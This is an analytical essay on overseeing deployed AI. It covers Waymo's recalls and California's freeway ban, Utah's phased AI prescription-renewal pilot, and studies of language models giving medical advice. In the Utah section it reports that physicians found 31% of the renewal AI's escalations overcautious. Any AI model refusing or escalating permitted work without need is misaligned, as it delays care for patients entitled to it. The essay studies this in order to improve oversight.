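Media reports had prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car moved off while a student was crossing (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children. A week after the fix, an NHTSA official asked in an email whether the company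 had done so (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The update took 12 days to reach every car, so some of these incidents may have involved cars that did not have it yet. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

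A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a human error that the November update could not have prevented. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

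In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the school bus incidents it had counted happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post that draws on the agency's filing, also reports Waymo's reply that the company has received no citations since March.

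### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of 20 December 2025, when many Waymo cars stopped, was also within the declared domain, which does not require working traffic lights.

Waymo suspended its service in the city that evening and resumed it the next day. A suspension stops new trips but doesn't clear cars already stuck in traffic. Floods are often forecast, but a power cut can begin without warning while hundreds of cars are out. For such events, a company needs evidence that its whole fleet can get off the road safely and that enough staff are available to help.

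### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car slowed down and drove in. Its software did not require it to stop for such water on roads with higher speed limits.

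Waymo narrowed the domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. According to the report, Waymo modified "the approved scope of operation" to exclude these conditions, which implies that the scope had included them.

Waymo could impose the restriction quickly because it did not require new driving software, but its effectiveness depends on how well the company can predict floods. A burst water main on a dry day could still put a car in front of deep water, and the car would respond as it did before the restriction. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. NHTSA replied that the company would have to amend its report to describe the final remedy.

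### Freeway construction zones

The first known cases on freeways were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. A passenger in one of them told reporters that the car "started freaking out" near where the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

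In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, where a rule about not blocking other vehicles overrode the rule about remaining stopped. Testing whether the software can identify a cone or a bus would not expose such a fault.

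Waymo took its cars off freeways again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to the amended report from NHTSA, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures and give more remote help. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

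The cars entered closed lanes again in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three more incidents followed on 9 November, when cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

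### California's order

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. The DMV cited the three cars near Burlingame and the attempt to pass the police. It stressed that both came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

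The order applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo may still carry passengers on other roads, because the DMV used a power it gained in April to impose partial restrictions. The order will stand until Waymo shows the DMV that it has effectively corrected the problem. Its return to freeways therefore depends on evidence about construction zones, which a longer record of safe driving on ordinary streets would not provide.

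Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five US areas that had it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's order did not apply in the other three states. But all the cars run similar software, so evidence of a fault in one state is also evidence about the cars in the others.

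On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One, covering 4,488 vehicles, concerns closed freeway lanes, as Rivers reports. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt in these incidents and that it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this on 6 November. At the end of November the cars were still off the freeways, and the closed-lane recall had no permanent fix.

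### Who reduced the cars' authority, and how fast

| Condition | What the car did | Who narrowed the domain | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, from September 2025 | Usually stopped or slowed, then drove on | Nobody; Waymo changed the software | Fix complete 56 days after the first known case |
| Power cut, December 2025 | Stopped, often in traffic | Waymo | Same evening |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Detected the water and only slowed | Waymo | Same day |
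| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Drove past the signs | Waymo | After meetings that began nine days after the first case |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Drove between the cones | Waymo | Next day |
| Closed freeway lanes, from October 2026 | Entered the lanes | California, then Waymo elsewhere | 41 days after the first case in the recall documents |

Waymo narrowed its driving domain within hours when one event was dramatic or several cars failed together. It was slower when failures were scattered over weeks, as in October 2026, although eight separate cases are arguably stronger evidence of a persistent fault than seven cars entering one set of roadworks. A stopping rule set in advance would have removed Waymo's discretion over when to act. For example, if the rule had been to leave the freeways after a third entry into a closed lane, its cars would have been off them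 before the three incidents of 9 November.

Waymo, the state and the school district also had to decide where to set the new limits. Waymo could not exclude only closed lanes, because a car that cannot reliably recognise a closed lane cannot obey that limit. A usable limit has to depend on something the car or its operator can determine beforehand, such as the type of road, the time of day or the weather forecast. That is why a fault in construction zones led Waymo to exclude every freeway. The Austin school district similarly asked for a halt at certain hours, which would have kept the cars away from most school buses but also ruled out much harmless driving.

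### Rare conditions inside a broad domain

A domain that includes freeways also includes closed freeway lanes unless they are explicitly excluded, and test mileage may contain very few of them. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo's fleet would have covered roughly 22 million miles in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. There were 11 known entries into closed lanes in that period, which would be about one for every two million miles.

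At that rate, California's minimum of 50,000 test miles per stage would have about a 2.5% chance of including at least one. That figure understates the chance for freeway testing, because most of the fleet's miles are on ordinary streets. If a tenth were on freeways, 50,000 miles of freeway testing would have about a 22% chance of showing the fault.

More mileage is therefore an inefficient way to find such faults. A developer can instead list the conditions that a phrase such as "freeways" or "all rain" covers, and test each one. It can lay out cones on a closed track in many arrangements, or insert roadworks into recorded drives. The developer still has to think of each condition first. Roadworks and school buses are foreseeable, but the school-bus fault appeared only with a particular software release, so the developer has to repeat the tests on every release.

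### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo answers criticism of these episodes partly with its crash record. When it announced the closed-lane recall, it said that its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and greatly reduces injury crashes. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that, when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians but accepted that high standards also require it to acknowledge its faults.

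The safety record matters because a regulator that took every Waymo car off the road over the school bus violations would probably cause more injuries than it prevented, since people would travel with human drivers instead. Human drivers also break the law around school buses. In the January case in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before it decided on the recall.

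However, a crash rate is a poor measure of these faults. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases behind the 2025 recall or in the closed-lane cases, so those failures add nothing to the count. Even if some had ended in a crash, the overall rate would hardly change. For example, if closed lanes made up one mile in 100,000 and were 1,000 times as dangerous as other driving, they would raise the overall crash rate by only 1%, although a road worker would face an extreme risk from each car that entered. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, so it cannot show whether the California order makes freeway travel safer or more dangerous.

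NHTSA is asking whether one remedy corrected one defect, and the DMV acted on a hazard to freeway workers, who never chose to ride in the cars. Neither regulator disputed Waymo's average safety record, and both could believe that it drives better than most people. The DMV's narrower restriction keeps the benefit on city streets, where the evidence is strong, and removes driverless cars from roads where the evidence is weak. It also stops many trips that would have met no roadworks, but that seems justified until Waymo has better evidence, because three of its cars were in a closed lane months after it said it had corrected the fault.

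### Testing whether a fix worked

After a software fix, engineers need new evidence of how the cars will behave, because the earlier validation tested different software. They may show that they have removed the cause they found, but the same failure can have another cause, as it did in Austin when a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. The fix can also create a new fault. For example, software that gives cones more priority might brake too readily at freeway speed, with other vehicles close behind.

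NHTSA's observation that most school-bus incidents came after the fix is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the fix made no difference. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the period since is several times as long. In an invented example, 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten would mean that 60% came after the fix, even though the rate had fallen from ten a month to three. The useful figure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo needs it to support its claim to be better than human drivers, and NHTSA needs it to check that claim. NHTSA would also want each later incident sorted by cause, because a lower rate could hide a new fault.

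The same arithmetic applies to closed lanes. Suppose that, before a fix, one in every 200 cars that reach a closure drives into it. If the fix does nothing, the next 100 encounters still have a 61% chance of passing without a failure. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 600 clean encounters to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to show that the rate had fallen to one in 1,000. Those encounters would have to vary in layout, lighting and traffic.

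Time without an incident is a poor substitute for a count of the lane closures the cars met. The earliest closed-lane case in the November recall documents came 14 weeks after Waymo returned to the freeways in June. If the cars entered no closed lanes in between, the fix would have looked successful all summer. The filing lists what Waymo changed but not how many closures it tested the new software on. Waymo could first run the next version with trained drivers at the wheel, and publish how many closures the cars met and how many they would have entered without intervention. It could then return driverless cars to a few freeways and state how many failures would lead it to withdraw them again.

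## Utah's prescription renewals: authority raised in phases

Waymo's authority grew and shrank with the area where its cars could drive. Utah is trying a different method with software that renews prescriptions. The software's task stays the same, but the state plans to remove physicians' checks in phases.

The software comes from Doctronic, a company whose AI chat assistant answers health questions. When a patient on a long-term drug runs out of refills, a clinician normally has to authorise more, and a patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Doctronic's AI questions the patient and recommends or refuses a renewal within minutes.

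Utah's licensing rules do not allow software to renew prescriptions. In October 2025 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, its Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic therefore signed a 12-month contract (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*). The division promised not to enforce its licensing rules against the AI's renewals, or certain conduct rules against the physicians whose names appear on them. Patients keep their right to sue. Federal law still applies, though Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled no plan to intervene. The service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. The Utah Department of Commerce announced it on 6 January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership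 for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

### What the AI may renew

The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a record of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. The AI then asks why the patient takes the drug and how well it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses or tests. If the AI judges a renewal appropriate, it authorises a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days.

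The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician. The AI must also pass a case to a physician when:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- the patient's answers conflict, or the case is complex or outside clinical guidelines;
- the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing harm;
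- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal, so a trained person still handles every prescription in all phases.

The agreement covered 192 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners. Clinical experts had removed several riskier drugs from the list before launch, but members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards later objected to others. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate for headaches, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. That leaves 190, the number given in Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*. In its May 2026 memorandum, the office also proposed conditions for three drugs that prevent blood clots. The conditions include questions about bleeding before each renewal, current laboratory results, and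 a physician visit after about 90 days.

### The three phases

| Phase | Cases, as signed in 2025 | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Review every decision afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | Review 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

The AI gains the most authority between phases one and two. In phase two, a physician can still phone a patient about a mistaken renewal, but the patient may already be taking the drug.

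Press accounts disagree about the numbers because the office changed the threshold for phase two. Originally, the whole pilot was to advance after 250 cases. According to the FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. If the groups are the nine drug classes listed in the agreement, completing phase one would take at least 2,250 prescriptions.

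Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check only a 10% sample of decisions in phase two. The signed agreement requires them to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in that phase, and the FAQ lists no change to this rule. Full review therefore still applies in phase two, and the 10% figure probably comes from phase three.

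Counting by group is an improvement because, under the old rule, nearly all of the first 250 prescriptions could have been for blood pressure and cholesterol drugs, and the AI would then have started renewing blood thinners with almost no evidence about them. Now physicians keep handling renewals for a rarely requested group until that group has its own track record.

However, the FAQ counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. A patient who forgets to mention kidney disease will probably forget it each time, so 250 prescriptions from 100 people provide less evidence than 250 from 250 people.

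### Measures without pass marks

The safety plan attached to the agreement names what Doctronic must measure in phase one: how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. It gives no figure that any of these has to reach. Utah's later agreements do, as the FAQ and a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce show:

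| Pilot | Task | Agreement with physicians needed to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing about 190 common drugs | No figure |
| Legion Health | Renewing psychiatric drugs | Over 98% of the first 250 requests, then over 99% of the next 1,000 |
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions for acne | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stop" (a condition that rules out treatment by the AI) |

Without a pass mark, reaching 250 prescriptions shows only how much the service has been used. The office still has to approve the next phase and can end the pilot at any time. But nobody outside the office can tell what result would make it withhold approval or end the pilot, or whether one dangerous renewal would outweigh hundreds of sound ones. The agreement also doesn't specify a result that would return a drug group to full review, whereas in the first-prescription pilots a severe adverse event or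 critical system failure does this automatically.

A pass mark would still leave some doubt about a system's reliability. To exceed 98% agreement in 250 cases, the system can disagree with physicians at most four times. A system that physicians would agree with 99% of the time in the long run has an 89% chance of passing, while one they would agree with only 97% of the time still has a 13% chance. The mark is useful mainly because the company and the state have to agree on it before they see the results.

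### A study of a different task

Doctronic supported its application with a study that both of its founders helped write. Across 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these results convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely and also impressed the Utah Department of Commerce.

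The percentages imply that the diagnoses differed in 95 visits but the plans in only four, so in at least 91 visits the AI and the clinician named different illnesses and their plans still counted as aligned. This can easily happen in urgent care, where many viral infections are treated with rest and fluids.

The decision to renew a prescription depends on whether anything has changed since a doctor chose the drug and dose. A recent kidney test or a hospital's discharge letter may show such a change. The office acknowledges in its memorandum that Surescripts does not reliably contain either, and that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. Its example is metformin, a diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, for which a doctor may need to know how well the patient's kidneys work. A study of new complaints in urgent care could not measure how often the AI would renew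 a drug that had become unsafe.

The office nevertheless decided not to require access to health records. It argued that other prescribers often lack them too. A Utah pharmacist, for example, can issue an emergency 30-day refill from the pharmacy's own records, and telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. The memorandum concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may remember them. It recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

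Before launch, Doctronic could have done a more relevant test by running the AI in shadow mode at a clinic with full records and counting the renewals that those records showed to be unsafe.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that means:

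| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Found it overcautious | 87 |

A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI's decisions. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians found the decision appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals. This implies that neither physician found the decision appropriate in about 22 of the 65 disputed renewals. Both 91% and 97% would fall short of the threshold Utah set for Legion Health.

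Both outlets give the percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The uncertainty depends on how small it was:

| Recommended renewals | 95% interval around 91% | 95% interval around 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% to 95% | 92% to 99% |
| 250 | 87% to 94% | 94% to 99% |
| 1,000 | 89% to 93% | 96% to 98% |

With 100 cases, the first physician's long-run rate of disagreement could be anywhere from one renewal in 20 to one in six.

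The office welcomed the AI's overcaution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare some of the 87 patients an unnecessary delay, but it could also approve renewals for some of the 193 whose requests physicians agreed to hold back. After such a change, the figures from the first five months would come from a stricter system than the one in use.

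### Agreement with physicians as a yardstick

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If a hospital stopped a patient's drug last month and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. Errors caused by missing information are probably the most worrying kind in this pilot, and measuring agreement between the AI and physicians cannot detect them, however many cases it includes. To catch them, physicians would need the patient's full record for at least a sample of cases.

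The 97% also comes from a one-sided check. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The second physician overturned about two thirds of the first one's objections, which shows how much physicians differ on such cases. The second might also have objected to some renewals that the first approved. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, claims that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. To establish that, second physicians would also have to review a random sample of approved cases.

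In a letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. A physician who sees "renew" next to a tidy summary may look less carefully for a reason to refuse. Doctronic could measure this by having some physicians decide before they see the AI's answer, or by slipping in test cases with known dangers and counting how many the reviewers catch.

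Raw agreement also counts a disagreement about a vitamin tablet the same as one about a blood thinner. The office has partly corrected for this by having each disagreement rated for risk. About three months after launch, no reported case had been rated above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had also received no reports of serious safety incidents. Both findings are reassuring, but a physician had approved every renewal, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the AI and the physician together.

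Patient outcomes would be a better measure, as later cancers were in the Swedish breast-screening trial. Doctronic has to report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient whose blood pressure drug causes a fall may go to a hospital where nobody knows about the pilot or connects the fall to it. The office doesn't yet have robust evidence of a benefit either, but it plans to study outcomes in later phases, including whether patients take their drugs more regularly.

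### What clean cases could rule out

If physicians found no dangerous renewals in phases one and two, the rule of three would rule out a rate above about 1.2% after 250 cases and above about 0.3% after 1,000. At a rate of 0.3%, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year would still issue 300 dangerous ones.

If the 250 prescriptions came from only 100 patients, and the AI made the same mistake every time a patient returned, the first limit would be 3% instead of 1.2%. The office's memorandum also acknowledges an unknown bias in who chooses to use the service, so later patients may differ from the first ones. People who try an AI prescriber in its first months may be younger and healthier than those who would use it if their clinic recommended it.

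Whether 0.3% is acceptable depends on how often clinicians renew a drug they should have stopped, and the pilot does not measure that. The memorandum notes that doctors in ordinary practice often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, so the AI might be safer. Utah could find out by randomly assigning requests to the AI or to ordinary renewal and following both groups of patients through their health records.

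### Errors that a small sample would miss

In phase three, physicians may check as few as 5% of renewals. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance that any given renewal is both dangerous and in the sample is 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. The number of renewals, N, needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one error is given by:

(1 − 0.05 × 0.001)ᴺ = 0.05

| Share reviewed | Renewals before an error is likely to be caught | Dangerous renewals by then |
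|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 30 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 60 |

At 1,000 renewals a month, reaching 60,000 would take five years, but Utah can run a pilot for only three. On average, physicians would not have reviewed 57 of the 60 dangerous renewals. The calculation also assumes that a physician recognises every dangerous renewal in the sample, which is unlikely if the danger appears only in a record the physician cannot see.

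Checking the riskiest drugs more often would work better than a 5% random sample of all renewals. In an invented example, blood thinners make up 2% of renewals and account for all the dangerous errors. If physicians reviewed every blood thinner renewal and nothing else, they would probably catch an error within 3,000 renewals instead of 60,000, with less than half the work. They would still need a small random sample of the other drugs, in case those had dangerous errors too.

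### Calls to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

The next day, the state rejected the call for immediate suspension in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI* (2026). Its main reason was that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That is a reasonable argument against immediate suspension, but it does not address the board's objection to phases two and three, when patients would get their drugs before any physician had looked at the case. The office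 and the board have since formed a joint working group.

Other critics focused on the evidence. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026), which summarises a commentary in a medical journal, objected that little was known about the system's performance before launch and that nobody planned an independent evaluation. It also noted that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. Patients could miss those visits even if an AI made every renewal correctly.

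In its June letter, the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe, effective and equitable. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish this, and asked for tests of whether the AI misses significant problems or serves some groups worse than others. The college also argued that physicians should stay involved because they had questioned some of the renewals. That argument is weaker, because second physicians dismissed most of those objections.

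The state has met one of these demands by starting an independent evaluation. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and Fierce Healthcare's report on that period gives no results from the evaluation. The office's FAQ, which also covers pilots approved in autumn 2026, doesn't mention a move to phase two. It lists October 2026 as the end of Doctronic's term and mentions no extension, which would need a new decision. In its drug list, Doctronic nonetheless advertises an AI with authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop".

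### First prescriptions for acne

In September 2026 Utah's pilots expanded to initial prescriptions through a different company, Nolla Health. Its AI examines photographs of an adult's face, asks clinical questions and chooses among approved creams and gels for acne (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Two more pilots, August AI's for prescription refills and Expect Fitness's for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by 8 October.

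Nolla's AI may well be safer than Doctronic's renewal AI, even though it makes the diagnosis as well as writing the first prescription, because the wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. That evidence at least concerns the task the AI will perform, unlike Doctronic's urgent-care study.

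A physician approves every prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The office's FAQ describes stricter rules for such pilots. Two physicians approve each early prescription, and the AI can act first only after "hundreds of cases."

The difference matters most for the hard stops, such as pregnancy, which the AI must never miss. If ten of the first 100 patients have a hard stop and the AI catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Nolla could test this more thoroughly, without waiting for patients, by running the AI on several hundred invented cases that each contain a hard stop.

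## Language models and agents: test scores against real use

Utah's prescribing pilot confines an AI chat assistant to one decision about roughly 190 drugs. Most language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer requests in words or code, have no such limits. The same model may explain a rash to one user and rewrite payroll software for another.

A general-purpose model is much harder to validate than a program that reads mammograms, because users decide what to ask it, and they ask for different things as they learn what it can do. A hospital can exclude a scanner that its software handles badly, but the maker of a chat assistant can't list in advance every question the assistant should refuse. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a careful study may describe a model that few people still use.

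An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It can delete a file or send an email before anyone has read its answer.

### Medical advice: where the information was lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three models or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

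Each model did well when the researchers gave it the whole scenario. The table shows how often a relevant condition was still present at each later stage:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

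The average fell by about 26 percentage points between the first two rows and by at least another 34 between the last two. The larger drop therefore came after the model had mentioned a correct answer.

The first loss happened partly because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and participants added symptoms later in just seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

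The second loss happened because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

People who used a model chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. When tested alone, the models chose the right action in only 56.3% of cases, so they would not have been safe guides to how urgently someone needs care even if the conversations had gone perfectly.

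Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with a second language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. A simulated patient may pass on the facts more completely than a person does, which would remove the difficulty the test needs to measure.

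The participants were acting, and someone in real pain might describe symptoms better or worse. The models are also old. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, released a preprint in April 2025 and published the journal version in February 2026. Newer models know more medicine and may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not show that their questions had improved.

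### Simulated cases and real visits

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, report much better results from a different kind of test, in which Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, worked through cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering virtual tests. It diagnosed up to 85% of the cases correctly.

The system's lead over doctors is harder to judge. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that the 21 physicians in the study, who scored 19.9%, had no access to search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Doctors normally have all three and would probably have scored higher with them.

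A medical journal also selects unusual cases, so the score may not apply to everyday complaints. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* adds that the system worked from curated case records, not with live patients. The study therefore measured whether the system asks useful questions and reasons well from the replies. It did not measure whether a frightened patient replies accurately, and it could not measure whether patients recover sooner.

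A study observed real visits at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda had first used fixed decision trees to remind clinicians what to do for common conditions, but these could not cover the variety of patients. It then introduced a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician asked, and audited 100 random cases before developing the tool further. Even if an audit of that size finds no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be 3%, so the audit can justify little more than a larger study.

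*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the larger study, which Penda ran with OpenAI. The new version, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible errors, and the clinician decides whether to change anything. Independent physicians rated a sample of the 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool also prompts clinicians to complete their notes, so part of the improvement may come from better notes rather than better care.

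Penda's result supports letting the software do what it did in the study, which was to warn clinicians in clinics like these. Microsoft's scores are more impressive, but so far they support only a prospective trial of the system as a second opinion, with a doctor gathering the facts. Neither study tested software that treats patients by itself. Bean and colleagues' results count against offering the three models they tested to the public, even as advisers, because people did no better with the models than without them.

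### Equal index scores, unequal work

Companies choosing a model for office work often start with its benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of marking the answers, and the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on that index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI gave both models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand, Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%.

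One reason is that a single index can combine different strengths. Lee compares the two models' predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index by 166 to 164 but trailed on software engineering by 164 to 167.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes office work difficult. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that developers want to run benchmarks quickly and automatically, which restricts the tests to tidy tasks with clear answers. Real work often requires finding the relevant background first and then judging what matters.

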